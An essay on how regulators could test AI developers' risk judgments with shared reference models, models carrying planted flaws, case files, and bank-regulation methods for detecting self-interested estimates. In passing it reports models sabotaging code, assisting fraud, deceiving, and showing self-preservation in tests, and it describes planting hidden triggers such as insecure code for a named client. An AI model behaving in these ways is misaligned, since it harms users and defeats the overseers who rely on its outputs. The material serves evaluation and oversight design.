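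Part of Cotra's objection still holds, however, because a template cannot give developers evidence that doesn't exist yet. Banks had records of prices and defaults when they filled in their forms. A developer that has to enter a probability of losing control of its model may simply make one up, and the regulator would then be comparing guesses that look more precise than they are. The regulator could instead start with narrower questions that developers can test, such as what share of staged sabotage attempts their monitoring misses. It could also accept "we do not know" as an answer if the developer explains what evidence would help and how it plans to get it.

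## Can developers be asked to judge the same system?

Even if every developer fills in the same template, their answers may differ only because their models do. Bank supervisors avoid this problem by giving all banks the same imaginary trades to assess. An AI regulator would need a reference case, meaning a system or a written file about one that every developer assesses under the same stated conditions. If the reference case is an actual AI model, it is called a reference model, and the organiser has to freeze it so that nobody tests an updated version.

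A bank can run a list of trades through its existing software, but a developer judges risk in several stages: elicitation (drawing out what the model can do), threat modelling, accounting for safeguards and reaching a verdict. A reference case may test one stage well and another hardly at all.

### Four possible reference cases

| Reference case | Stages it tests best | Main costs | What it misses |
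|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen open-weight model | Elicitation | Computing power and expert time | Safeguards, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them |
| Retired proprietary model held by a regulator | Elicitation, safeguards and verdict | Secure hosting, legal agreements and the owner's consent | Dangers that only newer models pose |
| Model with a planted flaw | Elicitation, especially of hidden behaviour | Training the model, confirming the flaw and keeping it secret | Threat modelling, and natural flaws that are harder to find |
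| Written case file | Threat modelling and verdict | Expert time to write a realistic file | Elicitation, because the test results are already in the file |

Developers could all test the same open-weight model, which anyone can download. Each could run a copy on its own computers without revealing anything about its own products, and retrain it to see what a determined attacker could achieve. The computing need not cost much. In a joint test by several governments, each model had ten attempts at each of 119 hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. That is at most about 3 billion tokens per model, or about $15,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million. The experts who run the tests and interpret the results would probably cost much more.

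Outsiders can also review how a developer tests an open-weight model. In October 2025 METR published recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments with gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's response. But a developer's verdict on a model that anyone can download is weak evidence of how it would judge a product behind its own filters. The organiser could ask developers to imagine the open model with filters, but it would then have to describe them, which means writing a case file.

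A retired proprietary model could come with its real filters, its monitoring and a record of how people misused it. Governments have had access to proprietary models before. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the American and British AI safety institutes ran separate, complementary tests on OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. The owner of a retired model may object that rivals could learn how it was built or find weaknesses that its current products share. The owner would also remember the verdict it had already published on the model. But the regulator could compare the company's judgment of its own product with its competitors' judgments of the same product, and it needs that comparison to detect self-interest.

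A case file might contain test scores, sample transcripts, a deployment plan and measured failure rates for each safeguard. It can cover more than the model, and Jackson and colleagues expect most risk modelling to assess the whole system, including its tools and interfaces. A file can also describe a system that nobody has built yet. The organiser could give each developer two versions that differ in a single fact, such as whether monitoring misses 1% or 10% of sabotage attempts. If a developer calls the risk "low" in both, the regulator can ask what the monitoring contributes to the developer's argument. But a file cannot show whether a developer's own testers would have found the dangerous ability it describes.

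### Why a planted flaw tests the level of the judgments

When developers judge an open-weight model, a retired model or an ordinary case file, nobody knows the right answer, so an error they all share would stay hidden. The organiser does know the answer if it plants the flaw itself. For example, it could train a model to write insecure code when a request mentions a certain client, then run thousands of such requests and find that the model does so 4% of the time. If the developers' median estimate of that rate is 0.5%, it is too low by a factor of eight.

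The organiser also has to include models without a flaw, because otherwise a developer that called every model flawed would get a perfect score. It should retrain the clean models too, in some harmless way, so that developers can't identify the flawed models just by detecting retraining. Ranking developers takes a fair number of models, because a developer that finds 80% of such flaws still has a one-in-three chance of finding all five in a set of five.

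In 2025 Anthropic ran a broadly similar experiment in which teams audited a model with a hidden objective. A regulator could adapt the design by using auditors from several developers and asking them for a risk judgment as well as a description of the flaw.

Researchers also use models with deliberate flaws to check their own tools. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that generates test scenarios and measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. The tool reliably separated ordinary models from intentionally misaligned ones. But the researcher specifies which behaviour to look for, and a developer assessing a new model may not know this. An exercise should therefore not reveal whether a model has a flaw, or what kind.

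A developer that finds every planted flaw might still misjudge the risk of catastrophe, for example by underestimating how many terrorists would try to use its model. To test more of the process, an organiser could also plant flaws in case files. For example, the summary might describe a filter as always on, while logs in an appendix show that it was off for a fifth of the tests. If a developer relied on the filter without noticing this, the organiser could prove the mistake.

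### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Developers came closest to judging the same system in summer 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and published the results alongside those for four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

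OpenAI's tests covered four areas. The Claude models were strong at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were weaker than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Two assessors could agree on these accuracy scores and still disagree about which company's models were safer.

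Anthropic looked at different behaviours, including flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini in line with its own models but was concerned about possible misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks. Neither company rated its own models best at everything, which is mildly encouraging for the idea of having rivals judge each other.

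But each company used its own tests, so the exercise did not produce two judgments on the same question, and nobody could measure how far the judgments differed. OpenAI warned that it did not aim for exact comparisons, because access was unequal and each company knew its own models far better. It studied what the models might attempt, without full threat modelling or estimates of real-world likelihood. In the table's terms, the companies tested elicitation and left out most of the rest.

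A comparison can be unfair to the company that designed it. For one of OpenAI's tests, human testers had found conversations that led particular OpenAI models to break their instructions, and OpenAI replayed those conversations to the Claude models. OpenAI expected the Claude models to do well because the testers had been looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The Claude models may have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. An organiser could reduce this problem by having every developer contribute tests or by writing new ones.

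The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and elsewhere, reported that frontier models had sabotaged code and assisted fraud in tests, but developers did not judge one another's systems in that work.

### What governments learned by testing the same models

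Government institutes have come closer to a common portfolio, but they compared test results rather than risk judgments. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, in autumn 2024. The institutes' international network now has ten members.

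All three institutes tested the model on a set of school maths problems, giving it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. The model first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, compared with 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software extracted answers differently and allowed different lengths of reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

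On a reading test, the institutes deliberately varied how they prompted the model. The US team had it reason through each question and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. The other two teams used basic instructions, and it scored 77.5 (Singapore) and 73.3 (UK). A developer that put less effort into prompting would similarly get lower scores, which would make its model look less capable and therefore safer.

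*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) describes the network's next exercise, which covered testing in different languages. The third, in July 2025, covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on two sets of hacking problems. The teams agreed on common settings, then changed one at a time. Most changes made little difference, but the choice of problem set mattered much more. In one series of runs, one model solved about 68% of the easier set and 11% of the harder one, while different prompts changed its scores by less than six percentage points. Developers given the same frozen model but free to choose their tests could therefore reach opposite verdicts even if they agreed on how to run each test.

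The number of attempts also affected the results, because on about half of the easier problems, a model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others.

Other institutes tested in nine languages whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and human reviewers checked the grades. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the AI graders disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than the humans in most languages. Developers that all relied on lenient AI graders would make the same optimistic error, so a regulator should have people check a sample of the grades.

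The institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods, and they have continued that work. Singapore AISI (2026) ran a further joint evaluation with South Korea on how agents handle sensitive data in routine use. No team in these exercises estimated the chance of a catastrophe or decided whether a model had crossed a developer's threshold. But the exercises show how much unbiased testers can differ before anyone makes such a judgment, and how much of that difference disappears when the testers can read one another's logs.

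### The EU's "safe reference model"

In the EU Code of Practice, a "safe reference model" is a baseline that a company can use to show that another model is just as safe. It is not a model that all developers assess. The Code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) lets a company skip publishing a summary of its risk report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it does not have to start again for Sonnet. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, claiming that one model is safe because a similar one is depends on comparing their benchmark scores and architecture, and companies usually have this information only about their own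 models. The article adds that a successful claim also exempts the company from having independent evaluators test the model.

The arrangement saves work, but it relies on the company's judgment of the first model. If the company was too optimistic about Opus, it will be too optimistic about Sonnet for the same reason. In a shared exercise, the regulator wants to examine the judgment of the reference model itself.

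Developers use similar comparisons outside the Code. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report, describes checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology tests than one already judged safe enough to release. It cautions that a new ability, such as using images to help with laboratory work, may need a separate assessment even if the model's general scores are low.

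### Objections to a shared exercise

Staff who know that a regulator is watching may be more careful with a test case than with a product their company wants to sell. The exercise would then measure what the company can do rather than what it normally does. This is still useful because a company that misses a planted flaw when it is being careful is unlikely to find one under commercial pressure. To learn about normal practice, the regulator could require each developer to use the same team and procedures as for its last release, then compare the records of the two assessments. If staff spent 400 hours on the test case and 60 on the product, the regulator should not assume that both received the same care. The comparison would not reveal every difference, particularly if senior managers overrule the safety team only when money is at stake.

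Reference models also go out of date. A model from last year may be so clearly below a threshold that every developer correctly calls it safe, so the regulator learns nothing about how they judge difficult cases. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Freezing the reference model prevents such changes but does not make it resemble the newest products.

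However, an old test can still expose faulty methods. The institutes' maths problems were already too easy for Llama, but they still revealed the flaws in the testing software. A regulator could replace the main reference model every six months and keep one old model for several rounds, to tell whether developers have become stricter or the new model is more dangerous. For abilities that no retired model has, the regulator could use a case file with invented but plausible test results.

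Safeguards pose a harder problem. A company may have built its filters for its own model and its monitoring for its own computers, and neither will necessarily work on a rival's system. Even simple tests can fail to work on another company's model. OpenAI left one group of tests out of its comparison with Claude because the two companies structure their instructions to models differently.

As in the template for biological weapons, the organiser can avoid part of this problem by asking for one judgment without safeguards and another with safeguards that it describes or supplies. A developer would then have to judge, for example, how much protection a filter provides if it stops 95% of known attacks but hasn't been tested against new ones. The answer would not show how well the developer understands its own filters, so someone would still have to inspect each company's real safeguards. Brundage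 and colleagues also warn that examining one component can lead people to the wrong conclusion about a whole organisation, since risk also depends on computing hardware and how the company makes decisions.

### How an exercise could run

A workable exercise would combine several kinds of reference case. Suppose five developers take part, and the organiser has a retired proprietary model or, if no company will provide one, a capable open-weight model. The organiser prepares six retrained versions of the model, three of them with different planted flaws, and a case file on how a company plans to deploy one of the clean versions. A possible schedule follows.

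| Weeks | What each developer receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless practice model and problems with known results | Scores and logs, so that the organiser can find software faults |
| 2 | The instructions and a list of the harms to assess | The threat scenarios and tests it plans to use, and the results that would change its mind |
| 3–6 | The six models, a standard set of tests and an equal computing budget | Results from the standard tests and its own, and a judgment on each model |
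| 7 | The case file and all five developers' test results, without names | A judgment without safeguards and another with the safeguards in the file |
| 8 | Questions from the organiser | Corrections and explanations, kept separate from the original answers |

Four weeks with the models is longer than some outside testers get. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists nine organisations that tested one frontier model before its release, and none had continuous access for more than three weeks. They also examined different risks, so their nine assessments did not amount to a comparison.

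The instructions would follow the same template and state how many attempts a model gets on each standard task and whether testers may retrain it. Developers could choose freely how to run their own tests but would have to record what they did. No developer would see another's judgments until all had submitted their final answers.

For biological weapons, the organiser could ask each developer to estimate the chance that a person with a biology degree and €50,000 would complete a harmless version of the task within a year, with the model's help. A useful answer might read: "We estimate 10% without safeguards (plausible range 4–25%) and 2% with the safeguards described in the file (0.5–8%). We assume the person can try again after a failed experiment. We would double the 10% estimate if the model could diagnose most failures from photographs." The developer would also say whether the model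 had crossed the relevant threshold in the developer's own policy, and attach its evidence.

Asking for developers' judgments before and after they see one another's results helps to show why they disagree. Suppose their first estimates for the version in the case file, without safeguards, are 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 40%, so the highest is 20 times the lowest. After they have seen all the test results, the estimates are 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 30%, and the highest is five times the lowest. Much of the original gap probably came from differences in elicitation, and the rest from differences in threat modelling and in how each company weighs evidence. But some developers may instead have used the results to guess their rivals' estimates and moved their own closer, so the organiser needs to keep the first answers and analyse both sets for signs of self-interest.

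The planted flaws provide a separate check. Five developers each look for the same three flaws, which makes 15 possible detections. If they make only four of those, the group is very poor at finding flaws of this kind, whatever its members say about the clean models. Three flaws are too few to rank the developers fairly, so the organiser should use them mainly to judge the group.

### No known exercise by a regulator

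As of December 2026, there was no public sign that any regulator had asked several AI developers to judge the same system, or proposed doing so. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. METR has run a pilot with four companies, but METR is not a regulator and did the assessing itself.

Governments have concentrated on testing models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the international network finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026, including advice on making their results comparable. Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that the US standards agency announced a platform the same month that uses exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. A regulator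 could use either to set the standard tests in a shared exercise, but would still need to collect the developers' judgments.

The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check how it works because the government has declined to release key documents about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

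## Can self-interest be told apart from differences of method?

If one developer rates a shared test system as safer than everyone else does, a regulator learns that the developer is lenient, but not why. The developer may use a lenient method in good faith, or it may have chosen the method because it gives favorable verdicts. Economists have studied the same problem in banks for more than a decade. They cannot observe motives either, so they look for a pattern that self-interest would cause but an honest difference of method would not.

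Suppose a bank estimates a company's probability of default (PD) at 0.8%, while the company's other lenders estimate it at 1%. The bank may simply have a different model. A year later, the bank is short of capital and so benefits more from a low estimate. If neither estimate has changed, there is no sign of self-interest. But if the bank has lowered its estimate to 0.6% while the others have stayed at 1%, a difference of method explains the gap less easily, because the other lenders have seen no improvement in the company.

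### Banks that share a loan

Several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan, and each must estimate the same borrower's probability of default (PD). Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used Federal Reserve data on 15 banks and 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan and quarter, they measured how far each bank's PD was from the median of the reporting lenders. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median, and another's were 69% above it.

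Banks with less capital tended to estimate lower probabilities of default (PDs). A bank whose Tier 1 ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) was one percentage point lower gave PDs about 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the other lenders'. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap in PDs between low-capital and high-capital banks could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by a third.

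Poor modelling should make estimates inaccurate in both directions, so it wouldn't explain why low-capital banks' estimates of the probability of default (PDs) were consistently low. Those banks might also just be bolder, so Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and its PDs still tended to be lower when its capital was lower. Low PDs don't cause low capital ratios, since they raise the ratio. The link between low capital and low PDs was stronger for loans that made up more of a bank's portfolio, where a low PD saves more capital, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders have less information to contradict the bank. Low-capital banks' PDs also explained less of the interest rates they charged, which suggests that these banks left things they knew about their borrowers out of the PDs. Plosser and Santos kept their main conclusion in the published version,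 *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018).

*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found less sign of a consistent tilt in PDs. It examined 659 loans, each held by at least two of nine large American banks in May 2011. Two banks' PDs for the same loan typically differed by about 0.17 percentage points, nearly half the median PD of 0.36%. Yet only three banks' PDs were significantly above or below the median bank's on average. The banks disagreed more consistently about the share of a loan they would lose after a default. For a typical loan, the bank with the lowest estimates would expect to lose about 28% and the bank with the highest 58%, so the bank with the highest would need twice as much capital for the same portfolio.

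Firestone and Rezende thought much of this disagreement could be legitimate, since banks differ in how they collect bad debts and have few defaults to learn from. Banks with low PDs did not tend to have low loss estimates too, though we might expect that pattern if they wanted to save capital in any way they could. But none of the nine banks could use its estimates to set capital yet, so the incentive to understate them was weaker than it would later be.

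*An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings* (Berg and Koziol, 2017) compared the probabilities of default that 40 banks in Germany assigned to 17,000 companies from 2008 to 2012. Consistent differences between banks explained only 5% of the variation. The other 95% was idiosyncratic, meaning that a bank's estimate could be higher than its peers' for one company and lower for another. If the ten largest banks had used the average risk weights of all the banks, their capital ratios would have changed by at most a tenth, or about one percentage point. *Consistency of Banks' Internal Probability of Default Estimates* (Stepankova, 2020) concluded that a considerable part of the variance was systematic, so the 5% figure may not hold for other data.

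A tilt that explains 5% of the variation is nearly impossible to detect in a single loan. But averaging over 100 loans shrinks the idiosyncratic part to a tenth of its size and leaves the tilt unchanged, so a typical bank's tilt is then more than twice as large as the idiosyncratic part that remains. Bank researchers have thousands of loans to work with, whereas a regulator of AI developers might have a handful of models.

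### Estimates against defaults and trading losses

Comparing lenders' estimates does not show which one was right. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) could check estimates against defaults because of how Germany introduced internal models for loans in 2007. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years, so for a while one bank's estimate of a company's probability of default (PD) could determine that bank's capital requirement while another bank's PD for the same company did not.

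For the same company in the same year, banks' estimated probabilities of default (PDs) were 22–29% lower where they determined capital requirements. Losses on the loans with lower PDs were similar or higher, and the banks charged higher interest on them, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. Behn and colleagues estimated that basing the requirements on actual default rates would have increased the capital needed for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

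The underestimation was worst where the banks reported the least risk. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06%, but 0.53% of borrowers defaulted, almost nine times the estimate. Honest errors would explain part of this, because the lowest estimates in any group include many that are low by mistake. By the same reasoning, the highest estimates should have been too high, but in the top quarter the default rate was still 1.2 times the average PD.

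Most of the underestimation came from loans that banks made after the reform, rather than from lower PDs on existing loans. Behn and colleagues acknowledge a more innocent explanation. A bank whose model happens to be optimistic about a company will offer it good terms and win its business, so the bank's new loans will tend to be those whose risk its model underestimates. They think the interest rates suggest this is not the full explanation, but cannot rule out that it contributed. AI companies could produce the same effect without dishonesty if the developer with the most lenient method usually released its models first.

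Trading provides a faster check. A bank's losses should exceed its 99% value-at-risk (VaR) on one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. This rate should hold however risky the bank's trades are, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly records from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013. On average the banks exceeded their VaR 0.54 times a quarter, close to the expected rate. But after a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it exceeded its VaR 1.17 more times the next quarter.

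The financial crisis could have caused both the low equity and the excess losses, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. They also used a threshold in the rules. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR five times in a year (each time is called an exception) faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital multiplier. A bank with four exceptions therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five already faces much of this penalty. The quality of a bank's model is unlikely to change sharply between the fourth exception and the fifth, yet banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it.

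### Where the bank evidence conflicts

*Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, 2026) found that banks short of capital did not report systematically different probabilities of default (PDs) from other banks. Jin and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve data on syndicated loans to estimate how each bank usually converts a borrower's profits, debts and size into a PD, and then looked at when it departed from that practice. Banks short of capital stayed closer to their usual practice, although a bank that wanted to understate its PDs would have had reason to depart from it. Jin and colleagues concluded that the departures mainly reflected information rather than incentives, but said they could not fully rule out the bias that earlier studies had found.

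Capital may also be the wrong incentive to look at. Banks in the euro area can pledge company loans as collateral when they borrow from the central bank. *Corporate loans, banks' internal risk estimates and central bank collateral* (Calza, Hey and colleagues, 2021) compared banks' ratings of companies with the central banks' own ratings. The banks were more cautious than the central banks on average, but significantly less so about the loans they had pledged, especially large ones. A shortage of cash partly explained this pattern but a shortage of capital did not, so a test for the effect of capital alone would have missed it.

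Researchers can also use self-interest to explain opposite results. Plosser and Santos found the strongest effect among risky borrowers and explained that a bank must cut a high probability of default (PD) by more to save the same capital. Behn and colleagues found it strongest among safe borrowers and explained that a small cut in a low PD saves a lot of capital. Both arguments are sound, and the two teams measured the gap differently. But if self-interest can explain either result, neither is strong evidence for it by itself. A regulator should write down what pattern would count as self-interest before it sees the data.

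The evidence is strongest where researchers could check estimates against outcomes, as with the German loans and the trading losses. It is too mixed to support a general rule that banks short of capital understate their probabilities of default. All these studies describe average tendencies across many banks, so they would not justify accusing any particular bank.

Self-interest can influence the choice of method, so both can explain the same low risk estimate. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, collected data on how banks calculate market risk, including the length of their price history and their simulation method. These choices systematically affected the risk that banks reported, and banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. Such a bank could truthfully tell its supervisor that its estimate was low because of its method.

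### The own-model discount

AI developers have no capital ratio that rises and falls, but each gains more from a low rating of its own product than from a low rating of a rival's. A regulator could use this by asking every developer to rate its own current model, its rivals' models and a reference model that none of them is selling. The own-model discount is then:

own-model discount = (developer's rating of its own model − peers' average rating of that model) − (developer's rating of the reference model − peers' average rating of the reference model)

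In this example, developer A and its peers estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe, in powers of ten.

| | A's rating | Peers' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own model | −4.0 (1 in 10,000) | −3.0 (1 in 1,000) | −1.0 |
| Reference model | −3.5 (about 1 in 3,200) | −3.0 (1 in 1,000) | −0.5 |

A rates its own model's risk at a tenth of its peers' rating. But A also rates the risk of a model it has no stake in at about a third of theirs, so general leniency accounts for half of the gap in powers of ten. The remaining discount is −1.0 − (−0.5) = −0.5, which means A is about three times more lenient towards its own model than towards the other one.

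The subtraction removes A's general leniency, the true danger of each model and any error that all the developers share, so it cannot detect shared optimism. It also assumes that A would be equally lenient about both models if it owned neither. But a developer may be strict about biological weapons and relaxed about sabotage, so the regulator should compare ratings for the same harm and use a reference model that resembles the products.

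A developer that knows the formula can also hide its discount by rating every model leniently. If A had rated the reference model −4.0 instead of −3.5, its gap would have been −1.0 on both models and its discount zero. The regulator should therefore also check for general leniency, using reference models in which it has planted flaws. A developer that underrates a planted flaw cannot explain its low rating by saying that its peers are too strict.

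### How many judgments a regulator would need

Suppose each judgment has an independent random error of 0.5 powers of ten, or about a factor of three. A's judgment of its own model then has a variance of 0.25 (0.5 squared), and the average of three peers' judgments has a variance of 0.083. The gap on A's model therefore has a variance of about 0.33. The gap on the reference model has the same variance, so the discount has a variance of 0.67 and a standard error of about 0.82. With a discount of −0.5, the 95% range runs from −2.1 to +1.1. A might be anywhere from 125 times more lenient towards its own model to 12 times stricter, so one pair of judgments provides almost no evidence about self-interest.

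Asking about more scenarios helps much more than adding peers, which would hardly reduce the noise because much of it comes from A's own two judgments. For example, the regulator could specify four kinds of harm and four kinds of user, and ask for a judgment on each of the 16 combinations.

| Design | Standard error of the discount |
|---|---|
| One scenario, three peers | 0.82 |
| One scenario, unlimited peers | 0.71 |
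| 16 scenarios, three peers, independent errors | 0.20 |
| 16 scenarios, three peers, errors with a correlation of 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Average discount of four developers, 16 scenarios, independent errors | 0.07 |

With 16 independent scenarios, the 95% range around a discount of −0.5 is −0.9 to −0.1, which excludes zero, but random error would still hide a true threefold discount about three times in ten. Four developers that each rate four products and a reference model in every scenario would have to make 320 judgments in total. If the typical error is 1.0 instead of 0.5, as the disagreement about the ammonia plant suggests it could be, the regulator would need 64 scenarios for the same precision.

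A developer's errors will probably be correlated between scenarios. If A overestimates how much sabotage its monitoring would catch, its ratings will be too low in every sabotage scenario, and averaging them will not remove the mistake. Suppose each developer's errors on a given model have a correlation of 0.2 between scenarios. Sixteen scenarios are then worth only four independent ones, and adding more cannot reduce the standard error below about 0.37. The mistake cancels out if A also makes it about the reference model, but if A makes it only about its own model, an honest error cannot be told apart from self-interest.

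Peers' errors can also be correlated. If all three peers rely on the same public test, their average is not much better than a single opinion, and the standard error for one scenario rises from 0.82 towards 1.0.

A regulator that tests for discounts in many places will find some by chance. With five developers and four kinds of harm, it would run 20 tests. At the usual 5% significance level, it should expect about one false alarm even if no developer favours its own model.

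It is much easier to find out whether developers as a group favour their own models. If every developer rates every other developer's model, their general leniency cancels out in the average discount. Their ratings of the reference model also cancel out, so the regulator does not need one for this calculation. With four developers and 16 scenarios, the standard error of the average is only about 0.07, so even a twofold average discount would be easy to detect. The bank studies similarly measured a tendency across many banks. If the average discount were large, a regulator could require a margin of safety from every developer without proving that any one of them was biased.

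### When a developer knows its own model better

A developer may have good reasons for a lower risk estimate than its peers, because it has tested its model for months and seen how staff and customers use it, while they may have had a few weeks. Jin and colleagues found that banks with longer relationships with a borrower reported lower PDs, and attributed this to private information. Some of that information is probably real, because banks act on it. *How Do Lead Banks Use Their Private Information about Loan Quality* (Balasubramanyan, Berger and Koepke, 2016) found that the banks that arrange syndicated loans keep a larger share of term loans when their private information is favourable. A developer could similarly back a low rating with money, for example by posting a bond that it would lose after a serious incident.

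Developers' better information about their own models can produce a discount even if every developer is honest, when estimates are averaged in powers of ten. Suppose half of all models carry a risk of 1 in 100 and the other half 1 in 10,000, and only a model's developer knows which kind it is. An honest outsider would give every model the average probability, about 1 in 200, which is −2.3 in powers of ten. Honest developers would give −2 half the time and −4 the other half, for an average of −3. The average discount would be −0.7, or about fivefold, without any bias. A regulator that averaged the probabilities themselves would find no difference in this example, but then a few high estimates could dominate the result.

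A better solution is to give the peers the missing information and ask them again. Suppose A's peers read its test records and change their average rating of A's model from −3.0 to −3.7. The gap on A's model shrinks to −0.3. Since A was 0.5 below its peers on the reference model, the discount becomes +0.2, and the apparent self-interest disappears. If the peers still give −3.0 after reading the records, A's better information is a weaker explanation for the gap. However, A chooses what to put in its records, so the regulator should be able to request tests and logs that A did not volunteer.

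### When rivals have something to gain

The formula treats the peers' average as neutral, but A's peers are also its competitors. If they persuade a regulator that A's model is dangerous, A may have to delay it or add expensive safeguards. If A had no bias towards its own model but its peers exaggerated the model's danger threefold, the discount would again be −0.5, and the regulator would suspect the wrong company. Rivals could also agree, openly or not, to rate one another's models leniently, which would hide a real discount.

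Developers have some reason to avoid exaggerating the risks of a competitor's model, since a regulator may hold their own next model to the same standard. OpenAI and Anthropic did not simply favour their own models when they tested each other's in 2025, but little depended on the results. Exaggerating would be more tempting if the ratings could delay a competitor's release.

The regulator can reduce the problem by adding assessors with no model to sell. Suppose they rate A's model at −3.3 and the reference model at −3.0. Relative to their ratings, A's discount is (−4.0 + 3.3) − (−3.5 + 3.0) = −0.2, and A's rivals are 0.3 too harsh on A's model. The original discount of −0.5 then combines A's leniency towards itself (a factor of about 1.6) with its rivals' harshness (a factor of about two). The independent ratings also have random errors, so the regulator would again need many scenarios before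 trusting this split.

Bank supervisors have developed the means to give this kind of second opinion. The euro area's central banks rate companies themselves, which made the study by Calza and colleagues possible. In 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, announced that it would build its own models to check banks' results. McNamara and colleagues report that it had increased its staff of quantitative economists from 31 to 53. They also report that an anonymous Treasury official called the effort a waste of time, partly because government modellers had less experience than those at banks. AI regulators would have the same difficulty, and an independent assessor who knows much less than the developer brings back the problem of unequal information.

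### Evidence from inside the company

A discount gives the regulator a reason to look at how the developer reached its verdict. A good first step is to check the plan the developer wrote before testing. If A promised 50 attempts per task and stopped at ten after the model failed, the regulator can ask why, and whether A also stopped early on the reference model. The regulator should also look at changes of method. In 2012, after trades that cost it about $6.2 billion, JP Morgan recalculated the VaR of the office responsible using its 2011 method and got $129 million. According to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, the bank had not yet explained exactly how the old and new methods differed. If the bank had published both figures from the start, outsiders could have seen before the loss how the change affected its reported risk.

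Drafts can show whether a verdict became softer during review. Suppose managers made ten changes to a report's risk estimates shortly before a release, and nine were reductions. If increases and reductions were equally likely, a report with ten changes would have nine or more reductions only about once in 100 times. Reviewers may have good reasons for reductions, since first drafts can be too cautious. The regulator should therefore compare the changes with those made to the company's report on the reference model, which the company has no commercial reason to soften. A record would be most damaging if it showed that the testers' own estimate differed from the published one and nobody gave a technical reason. Records of this kind exposed Barclays' lowered LIBOR submissions, which would have looked normal in a comparison of banks' submissions.

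The regulator could also check whether a developer's verdicts become more lenient under commercial pressure, for example when a rival has just released a stronger model or the company is about to raise money. This is the closest equivalent to testing whether a bank's risk estimates fall when its capital does. However, there would be few cases to study. Begley and colleagues had 497 quarterly records, and five developers that each publish a risk report every three months would need about 25 years to produce as many. Pressure also tends to rise when models improve quickly, so the regulator would have to compare verdicts on models with similar test results.

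Thresholds allow a quicker test, similar to the one based on banks' fourth and fifth exceptions. A developer gains most from a slightly lower estimate when its model is close to a threshold that triggers costly safeguards. The regulator could collect numerical estimates from several developers, both for their own models and for the reference model. If the estimates for their own models cluster just below the thresholds while those for the reference model fall on both sides, differences of method would be a poor explanation, because leniency alone would not make estimates cluster there.

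## What outside assessors found when they checked developers' conclusions

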